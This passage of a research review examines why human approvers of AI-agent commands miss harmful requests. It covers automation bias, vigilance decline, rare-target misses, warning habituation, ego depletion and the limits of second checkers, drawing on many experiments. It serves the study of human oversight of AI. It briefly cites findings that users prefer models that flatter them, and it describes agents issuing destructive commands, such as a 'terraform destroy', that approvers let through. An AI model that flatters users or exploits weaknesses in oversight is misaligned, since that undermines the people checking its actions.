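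Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, object that the effect has little support outside simple tasks. They looked for it among expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues accept that result but deny that the study properly tested the effect. Even if they are right, the objection has some force, because only three of the 18 pooled experiments used experts. However, one simulator study that didn't find the effect can't establish that experts are immune to it.

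An agent that presents a finished command has already chosen the action, so approval gates involve the kind of automation where the harm seemed greatest. The evidence applies only partly to them, because people in these experiments had to take over the machine's whole task when it failed, which is harder than refusing a bad command. The lumberjack effect is more relevant to what happens after a refusal, when someone has to finish the migration or restore the service without the agent.

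### Warnings, confidence and explanations

Skitka tested the simplest remedy, warning people, in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's prompts against the gauges, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt.

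Only the lesson about errors reliably reduced how often students obeyed wrong prompts. Students who received it obeyed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong prompts (43%), compared with 3.8 for those told they could check the prompts and 3.3 for those told they must. The word "Verify" made no difference, perhaps because it appeared beside both right and wrong prompts and so didn't help students tell them apart. None of the warnings reduced omission errors.

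Showing people a failure may work better than telling them about it. Later laboratory work found that experiencing a failure affects people's behaviour more than a run of good service does. The gauge-watching experiment seems to contradict this, because a system that missed seven faults every ten minutes kept people no more alert than one that missed two. One explanation is that participants didn't know which faults they had overlooked, since those faults corrected themselves after ten seconds without any notice. Approvers often don't find out about failures either, so they can't learn from them.

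Another common proposal is to display the machine's confidence. An overall figure would probably not have helped Skitka's students, who already thought the aid less reliable than it was. A separate figure for each request could help more, if it is lower when the machine is wrong. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands are wrong, and that it marks 100 as uncertain, including 40 of the wrong ones. An approver who reads only the marked commands will see four-fifths of the errors while reading a tenth of the commands. If the agent's confidence is just as high when it is wrong, the marked commands will contain only about five errors, and the approver will skip the other 45. Even in the first case, ten errors are unmarked, and an approver who assumes that unmarked commands are correct will make the same omission errors as the students.

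Explanations may help more because they give the approver something to check, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that they can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice. An explanation that raises acceptance of good and bad advice alike doesn't help people distinguish between them. It may still increase the number of correct decisions, which makes the harm easy to miss. In a hypothetical set of 100 pieces of advice, 90 are right. Without explanations, people accept 72 of the right ones and reject six of the ten wrong ones, making 78 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 81 of the right ones and reject four of the wrong ones. They now make 85 correct decisions, but the share of wrong advice they reject has fallen from 60% to 40%.

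People follow wrong automated advice for different reasons. Some never look at the evidence against it, some look but don't take it in, and some understand the evidence but trust the machine more. A clearer display may help the first group, but it helps the last group much less.

### Answering before the machine does

People may stop thinking about a problem once they see an answer, so a designer can withhold the answer at first. Mitchell and colleagues' review of the risks of overseeing agents includes evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several methods, which they call cognitive forcing, for interrupting this tendency. One requires people to commit to an answer before they see the system's. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but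 people least liked the designs that reduced it most.

That dislike is a practical problem, because users can often switch off a tedious safeguard. If committing to an answer takes 30 seconds, 200 requests would take up an hour and 40 minutes of an approver's time. She might accept the extra step for the two or three requests a day that could destroy data, but she would reasonably resent it for the rest.

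The method also needs adapting for approval gates, where the request itself is the advice. An approver can't decide whether to allow a command before knowing what it is, but she can write down what she expects it to affect. Grigorev would presumably have written "the duplicate resources". That would have helped only if he had then seen a list of what the command would delete to compare it with.

### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

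The older aids issued short prompts about gauges. A language model gives advice in fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, and the user often has no gauge to check it against. In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" for what may happen as a result. In their definition, quoted by The Straits Times, a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own".

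This resembles a commission error, except that Skitka's students obeyed the prompt despite having a correct reading in front of them. Someone who surrenders in the Wharton sense may never form a judgement that could conflict with the machine's. The definition also covers people who are right to give up control, such as someone who accepts a calculator's answer to a long division. To show harm, an experiment has to include wrong answers from the model and compare people who have the model with people who don't, as Skitka's did with the aid.

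The evidence on how people handle wrong advice from language models largely matches the older findings. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced people do this too, especially just outside their own field, as when a seasoned programmer works with an agent in an unfamiliar programming language. Other studies they cite found that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Since people also dislike cognitive forcing, their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design helps them catch errors.

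The permission-prompt trial in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is closer to an approval gate than any of these. Its participants approved 55% of unsafe requests and Skitka's students obeyed 65% of wrong prompts, but the tasks differ so much that the figures could be close by chance. None of these studies provides much evidence about omission errors with language models, such as failing to notice a danger because the agent never mentioned it.

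### From the flight simulator to the approval gate

The automated aids in these experiments all fail far more often than an organisation would tolerate in real work, because the experiments would otherwise take too long. Skitka's students met 12 failures among 100 events in a little over an hour. If the aid had failed once in a thousand events, each student would have needed about 133 hours to meet the same number. Frequent failures also give participants more reason to check than an approver has, so in this respect these experiments probably underestimate how many harmful requests people let through.

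The low stakes may distort the results in the other direction. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and no one was at risk if a pink square missed a triangle on a map. Real danger might make people more attentive, but it doesn't always. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

Complacency appeared after only about 20 minutes in the participants who monitored gauges, so sessions of an hour or two can show how it begins, but not how someone behaves after working with the same agent for a year. That person may check less and less, or one serious mistake may make them permanently more careful.

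The experiments also made checking unusually easy. Both groups of students in Skitka's experiments had gauges that were always accurate, a few centimetres from the prompt, so a student who followed a wrong prompt had failed to glance at them. Approvers seldom have such a reliable source to check against. Even careful checking would miss some of the harmful requests they allow.

Taking advice also differs from authorising an act. The pilots and students were doing the job themselves with advice from a machine, and an event passed within seconds whether or not they responded. At an approval gate, the work waits for the approver's decision. This should prevent some omission errors, but it also means that an approver who refuses a command has to accept a delay, whereas a student lost nothing by ignoring a wrong prompt.

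## Experiments on fatigue, repetition and rare events

Long sessions, repetition and the rarity of harm can each make an approver miss things. By her fiftieth prompt, she may have been working for hours, the previous 49 prompts looked much the same, and perhaps none of the requests was harmful. If she then catches less, her manager will probably call it approval fatigue, though rest does not help equally with all three causes. Popular accounts add another cause, that every decision uses up some willpower, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

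### Time on task

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate.

In Mackworth's test, as Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step a second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about one movement in a hundred. They missed more skips after the first half hour and did no better for the rest of the session, but those who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully. Shalev calls the drop drastic, but the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about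 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, this fall in detection, called the vigilance decrement, was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

One group in Mackworth's experiment received a telephone message after an hour, encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement. It reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Another group was told to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference either. A banner that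 tells approvers to "review carefully" will probably have as little effect as the word "Verify" had on Skitka's students.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) disputes the older assumption that watching is easy and that attention fades because the watcher is under-stimulated. Blood flow in the brain, measured by ultrasound, changes as performance declines, and people who do these tasks report more distress and less engagement, especially when the task is difficult. Grier (2003) likewise attributes the failures to a decline in the mental resources for processing information, not to falling arousal. If this is right, watching an agent is tiring even during a quiet shift.

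Researchers still disagree about whether people who report fewer targets over time have become worse at spotting them or merely less ready to say that one is there. In the early 1960s Broadbent and Gregory found only a loss of readiness, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people did get worse at telling targets from non-targets. A later meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions supported Mackworth and Taylor's finding. More recently, Thomson and colleagues pointed out a flaw in many such measurements. People in these experiments make so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further, so a growing reluctance to report anything looks like a loss of ability.

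Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. Some participants also saw a few words for animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the analysis compared only these words with the targets, people had become less ready to say yes but no worse at telling the two apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of ability are artefacts of this kind, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

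Some of the reluctance may be sensible. An analysis of 30 published experiments supports the idea that people start out expecting too many targets and then adjust to the number they see. An approver who refuses less as the morning goes on may be learning how few requests should be refused.

Mackworth's half-hour limit, which Bainbridge cited, applies better to monitoring an agent than to answering its prompts. The skipped step that Mackworth's subjects watched for was over in a second, but a prompt stays on the screen, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. People who are monitoring also miss more when events come faster, even if the same share of them are targets. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute is therefore likely to be harder to watch than one that runs five.

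### Rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists have a job closer to an approver's. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that they study complex images that stay in view until they choose to move on. They still miss many of the targets when targets are rare.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. The volunteers were much less accurate when tools were rare, which psychologists now call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or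 more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and US airport screeners. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to nine months of normal breast screening at an urban hospital. Six radiologists later reread all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

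The cancers were identical, so they can't have been harder to see in the clinic. But rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a radiologist in a test session has no patient to alarm with a false suspicion, which makes it easier to say that something looks wrong.

A particular kind of target can also be much rarer than targets in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found only 27% of those. An approver who reliably stops reckless deletions might therefore still miss an unusual harm, such as a command that quietly makes a private file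 public, and a single catch rate for all harmful requests would hide this.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, decide sooner that nothing is there, and look at fewer of the objects in each image. Under signal detection theory, being less willing to report a target is the right adjustment to a lower base rate. Looking at fewer objects is a different problem, because people can't weigh evidence they haven't seen, such as the end of a command that an approver never reads.

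Some misses are simple slips, in which searchers who keep pressing the key for "nothing there" press it once too often. In some experiments, they caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A few seconds in which to cancel a yes could help an approver in the same way, but would not help one whose mind had wandered. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of images contained a target, with 60 participants, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

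The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to answer more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of trials with many targets, and telling people how they had done, raised the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Since forcing slower answers didn't help, disabling the "yes" button for five seconds may not help either, because people can spend that time just waiting.

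Planted targets are therefore the best-supported remedy for rarity, but they take extra work. Participants received feedback on the trials in the bursts, so an organisation that plants harmful requests would also need to tell approvers which ones they missed to reproduce the method. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

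### Repeated warnings

Habituation means that people respond less to a signal because they have seen it many times. It can happen even when the signal is often important. The usual explanation is that the brain stores a model of a familiar sight, and when the sight appears again, people rely on the model and look less closely.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists several earlier experiments that fit this. In one, after people had seen a message box many times in quick succession, only 14% immediately noticed that its text had changed. In another, showing a box more often cut the share who noticed a change immediately to about a third. But most of these experiments showed many warnings in a single session, so boredom or tiredness could also have played a part.

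Vance and colleagues first spread the exposure over five days. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 20 security warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four different versions, with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. They also saw 20 images of ordinary software that were new to them that day. The researchers included these to separate habituation from tiredness, because tiredness should dull the response to new and familiar images alike.

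Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with each repetition of a warning. People's eyes also stopped at fewer points on the screen, 9.1 on average on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance, but it recovered no more overnight than it did for warnings that stayed the same.

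This agrees with an earlier experiment, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), which scanned 25 people in a single session and then tracked the mouse movements of 80 others on their own computers. However, neither scans nor eye movements show whether people make worse decisions. Someone may glance only briefly at a familiar warning because she already knows the right answer is no.

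For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and had students install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for three weeks. Before each installation, a box listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on this list before they started. Half the students always saw the same style of box, while the others saw a style that changed each time, drawn from 16 designs.

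| Style of permission box | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

The 102 students in the final analysis saw fewer than five boxes per weekday on average, so long hours of watching can't explain the decline. The rarity of risky permissions can't explain it either, because more than a third of the boxes contained one. Ignorance is also an unlikely cause, given the quiz and a survey at the end in which the students still rated the risky permissions as far more worrying than the safe ones.

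The students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, since the apps were safe. Vance and colleagues raise this possibility. But both groups had the same harmless experience, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence for habituation. The 11-point fall among students with changing boxes could come from habituation or from learning that the warnings were harmless to ignore. Students who rejected an app also had to find another one to review, so they had a small reason to say yes, as most approvers do.

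Changing a prompt's appearance keeps people looking at it but gives them no more information to judge it by. The students could recognise a risky permission from a list of four, whereas an approver may study a brightly coloured prompt and still not know what the command will delete. Showing fewer prompts avoids this problem and may make people less likely to answer the important ones out of habit. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people remembered how they had answered previous warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed. An approver who has said yes to 40 requests to read a file may also approve a request to delete one.

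### Whether decisions use up willpower

"Decision fatigue" is the popular name for the idea that each decision draws on a limited reserve of self-control. Psychologists call the draining of that reserve ego depletion. If the effect were large, an approver's hundredth decision would be worse than her tenth even if the requests varied and harmful ones were common.

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings, which found that judges granted parole less often as a session went on and more often again after a food break. *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts* treats this analysis as a theory of how judges decide. The proposed explanation was that tired judges fall back on the easy answer, which is to keep the prisoner in prison. At an approval gate the easy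 answer is usually yes, so the same tendency would make approvers too lenient.

Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to appear late in a session and are less likely to win parole. Suppose, for illustration, that judges release 60% of prisoners who have a lawyer and 15% of those who don't, and that each session begins with the first group and ends with the second. The rate will drop from 60% to 15% before every break and jump back afterwards, even if no judge tires. Judges may also avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, and favourable rulings tend to take longer. It's impossible to tell from the rulings which explanation is right, because nobody assigned the cases to their places at random.

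Experiments can avoid this problem. Researchers usually give some people a task that demands self-control and others an easier version, then compare how the two groups do on a second task. They report the difference as *d*, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation.

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger and colleagues, 2016) pooled data from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people and found a *d* of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which is compatible with no effect. Baumeister and Vohs, who had both done several studies of self-control as a limited resource, questioned whether the procedure engaged the right mental processes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*. Vohs and many collaborators (2021) then published a larger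 test, in which 36 laboratories each used one of two procedures, with 3,531 people in total. The effect was 0.06 and not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was about 0.3, roughly the size the team had expected. When the team included the participants its own rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

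The most favourable of the large tests is *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), which found a significant effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. The effect rose to 0.16 when people who might have answered at random were excluded. An effect of 0.10 is tiny. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion did nothing.

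Supporters have also revised the theory. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* argues that people conserve their remaining energy rather than run out of it, which is why money can restore a tired person's effort. This version is more plausible, but its effects are hard to distinguish from those of ordinary incentives. An approver who skims because reading takes time and brings her no benefit is also conserving effort, and she might do so on her first prompt of the day, before she is tired.

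A small effect of earlier effort may be real, but these experiments don't justify setting a daily quota of decisions. They also don't show that a ten-hour shift is harmless, since they only test whether one task affects the next. Nor do the failed replications cast doubt on the vigilance decrement. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that the resource theory of vigilance concerns specific mental resources for controlling attention, not a general store of willpower, so the failed replications are not evidence against it.

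### Telling the effects apart

An organisation that can measure its approvers' catch rate can look for the cause of missed harmful requests by changing one thing at a time, such as giving approvers a half-hour break, changing the look of the prompts, or raising the share of harmful requests. A night's sleep is a poor test because it both relieves fatigue and partly restores attention to a familiar warning. If more than one effect is present, each change will recover only part of the loss in catch rate.

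| Effect | Sign by which to recognise it | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | The catch rate falls within a session, even for prompts that look new, and recovers after a short break | Breaks and shorter spells of monitoring |
| Rarity | The catch rate is low even when approvers are rested, and rises together with false refusals when harmful requests become common | Planted harmful requests, with feedback on the ones missed |
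| Repetition | The catch rate falls over days or weeks for prompts that look alike, and is higher for prompts that look new | Fewer prompts, or prompts that vary in appearance |

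## Studies of second checkers and shared responsibility

A company that doubts its approver may add a second. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug, airliners carry two pilots, and some software teams want two engineers to approve a change to a live service. The second person may catch what the first missed, but knowing that someone else is checking can make each of them less careful.

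### How responsibility blurs at a gate

Suppose an agent writes a change to a customer database for a junior engineer. She skims it and sends it for approval, because a senior engineer will read it anyway. He signs because he assumes that she has read it closely, since she knows the task. He also expects the database administrator, who has to sign too, to check the risky part. The administrator sees both names and the passed automated tests, and signs. Each of them made a reasonable assumption about the others, but nobody has read the change closely. If the company hasn't named an owner, each can say afterwards that the decision was someone else's.

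Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It often goes with social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when it is shared than when working alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment in which 140 people in 32 teams brainstormed with group software. Diffusion of responsibility helped explain why people loafed more in larger and more dispersed teams. Brainstorming differs greatly from approving commands, but many approvers also share a queue with colleagues they rarely meet.

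People can hand responsibility to a machine too. Skitka asked the students in her first flight simulations afterwards whether the automated aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more of its wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the events it failed to announce (0.44). Because they answered after the flights, some may have been describing what they had just done.

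### What a second checker is worth

Assume that a request goes ahead only if two people approve it, and that each of them, working alone, would miss 20% of harmful requests. Their misses are independent if one person's miss makes the other's no more likely. In that case they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. More generally, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

share that A misses × share of A's misses that B also misses

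If B misses everything that A misses, the pair misses 20%, the same as one person. This happens if the same requests fool both of them or if B always relies on A. The table gives two cases in between.

| How the two people check | Harmful requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| Their misses are independent | 4% |
| B checks properly half the time and otherwise copies A | 12% |
| They check separately, but some harmful requests are obscure | 13% |
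| B always copies A, or the same requests fool both | 20% |

In the third row, each person misses 5% of the plain requests and 80% of the obscure ones. Obscure requests make up a fifth of the total, so each person still misses 20% overall. Although the two never confer, together they miss more than three times as many harmful requests as you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates, because both tend to miss the obscure ones. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` was an obscure request, and a second engineer who read only the command would probably have approved it too.

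The arithmetic so far assumes that people check as carefully in a pair as they do alone. If knowing that someone else is checking raises each person's miss rate from 20% to 45%, the pair misses 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, which is no better than one person checking alone. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, cites a similar calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security. If social loafing lowers individual reliability by about 15% with each added person, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually become less reliable.

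A second checker also adds false refusals. If two checkers each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests, their mistakes are independent, and either can block a request, together they block nearly 10% of harmless requests.

### Two people watching one machine

Skitka's second experiment, published in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped to watch the gauges and the map while solving multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment did not find that pairs made fewer omission or commission errors than single students. On average, crews of either size missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. Two independent watchers who each missed 31% would together miss only about 10%, so either the pairs' watching was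 far from independent or the co-pilots were too busy with the multiplication problems to watch much.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, lists a study of professional aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) among those that found no advantage for teams. However, Skitka notes that the experiment with pilots run alongside hers at NASA, which appears to be the same study, had no group of pilots flying alone. It can show that two professionals working together still make these errors, but not how many errors the second pilot prevented.

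These experiments didn't record how often each person checked the automation, so they couldn't show whether anyone was loafing. In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues in Berlin measured this directly in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. People who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less often than people who believed they were alone, and were more likely to overlook its failures. However, the people working alone did so well that a pair had little room to do better.

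Cymek, Jahn and Manzey repeated the test with 36 participants, who did three tasks at once. In one, a program diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action, and participants could verify the diagnosis by opening two readings. People who thought they were alone fully verified an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with 85 for people who thought they had a partner. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner fully verified, pairs covered an average of 125. Two people who checked as often as the solo workers, and chose independently which diagnoses to check, would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore roughly halved the gain from adding a second checker. The researchers concluded that it cancelled the gain completely, because 125 was not significantly more than 112, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference of 13.

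The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they caught failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both. People who shared the monitoring, and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, pairs did no better than one person. This is plausible if, for example, a person working alone catches 80% of failures. Each member of a pair would then catch 60%, and together they would catch 84% if their misses were independent, which is hard to distinguish from 80%.

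Other participants shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. An earlier Berlin experiment, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing. This is the most encouraging result in the research on pairs, because a company can give individual feedback without hiring anyone.

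### Checking after someone else has checked

Approvers more often work in sequence, with one looking at a request that a person or program has already passed. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this with 42 students who searched 320 blurred pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The students could sharpen only a small square at a time by moving the mouse, so the researchers knew where they had looked. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards before them, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. (The robot only pretended to inspect anything, and the researchers had chosen the marks.)

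For the first three-quarters of the session, the robot's marks showed every defect. In the last quarter, they left out five. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3, which are miss rates of about 15% and 34%. Both groups uncovered around nine-tenths of each board, spent about the same time on it and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a software company could not detect the same problem by recording how long a reviewer kept a file open.

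The evidence is not strong, since the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. It also doesn't show that the students treated the robot as a teammate. No group saw the same marks from something described as an ordinary tool, so the result may have come from the complacency that appears with any reliable automation.

Cymek's later experiments used pairs of people and a harder task, finding a rare letter E in simulated breast scans. In the first experiment, the second inspector did not see the first inspector's marks. A person working alone found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%, more than the 65% expected from two independent solo workers. The pairs exceeded that figure because each member happened to find slightly more than the solo workers did. The members' own miss rates predict 73% if they worked independently, so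 the result doesn't show that partners made up for each other's weaknesses. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 for a person alone.

In her second experiment, the second inspector saw marks, supposedly from a partner, that were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), but they didn't find significantly fewer of the unmarked targets than people working alone. Pairs again did much better than one person, finding 67% of the targets in the last quarter.

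This seems to conflict with the circuit-board result. One possible reason is that the marks stopped completely here, while the robot continued to mark 19 of the 24 defects in the last quarter. Someone who sees no marks for 80 images may realise that something has changed and start searching harder. The partners in Cymek's pairs also never saw each other's real work, because she combined their results afterwards. Her experiments therefore can't show what happens when a second approver sees and copies a real mistake.

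Other research that Cymek reviews helps to explain when people loaf in sequence. In one experiment, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this did not happen after a less reliable colleague. In another, people had several tasks to do at once and could see a reliable partner's quality ratings. They checked much less than people working alone, although the pairs still found more defects than one person did. Many approvers also have other work to do and see requests that a usually competent colleague has already approved.

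### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have tested second signatures in practice for decades. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, perhaps by holding up the syringe and saying "five millilitres, yes?" Both kinds can leave the same two signatures on the chart. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, therefore warns that a documented check was not necessarily independent or attentive. The reasons it lists for nurses departing from the procedure include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

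*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the comparison was fair, the second nurse stopped about 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients, far below the 80% assumed above. The hospital needed about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error, and the researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

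According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a 2020 systematic review of double-checking by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one, and most of the studies it compared had not defined independent checking or measured how often nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is ineffective. That conclusion is too strong, because if most of the checks in a study were primed, a poor result shows little about independent ones.

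Direct observation supports this distinction. Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses giving medicines on children's wards and reported in 2021 that they nearly always carried out the required double checks, but hardly ever independently. These non-independent, or "primed", checks did not reduce errors compared with a single check. The study could not assess independent checks because they were too rare on those wards.

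Simulations show in detail how a double check can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that the nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but missed the mistake. Emergencies leave little time for checking, but staff also skipped steps in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving a patient an opioid. The median participant carried out one of the seven items on the double-check list. The most common was the dose, which 48% of participants checked.

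Surveys are much less informative. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Italian units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units that double-checked no drugs did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug. If checking caused the difference, units with no checks should have done worst. The units probably differ in other ways, such as how readily their staff report errors.

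### Whether being answerable improves checking

The feedback experiments suggest that people check more carefully when they expect someone to look at their own results. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students using an automated aid made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

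When Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in the flight simulator, however, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so the experimenters may have added little accountability. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place, so a company can't assume that telling careless approvers they are accountable will make them careful.

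Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. It helps if people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about how they reached the decision and not only about how it turned out. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they did.

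Judging approvers by outcomes has a further weakness when harm is rare, because even an approver who reads nothing nearly always has a good outcome. A manager who looks only at outcomes will praise that approver for years and then blame him when harm occurs. Reviewing how approvers decide gives the manager something to assess every week. The manager can ask, for example, what an approver expected a command to delete and where he had looked to find out. These reviews can also become a form to fill in, and the circuit-board students show that people can carry out every step of a search and still miss things. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga still treats whether scrutiny of the process yields more accurate judgements than scrutiny of the outcome as a question for research.

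### When a second signature adds safety

A second approval is most likely to add safety when the approvers decide separately and look at different evidence. One engineer might check the list of records that a command will delete while another, who knows the customers, checks whether anyone still needs them. They are less likely to miss the same problems than if both read the same command and the same summary written by the agent. Each should also know what they are responsible for checking and expect feedback on their own decisions, as participants did in the Berlin experiments in which pairs outperformed one person.

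A second signature mostly spreads blame if the second approver sees a colleague's approval first, has a full day of other work, and knows the company will attribute any failure to the team. It may still be necessary where the law requires two people, but the company shouldn't count it as a second check. If each approver also checks less carefully because of the other, the process could become less safe than it was with one approver.

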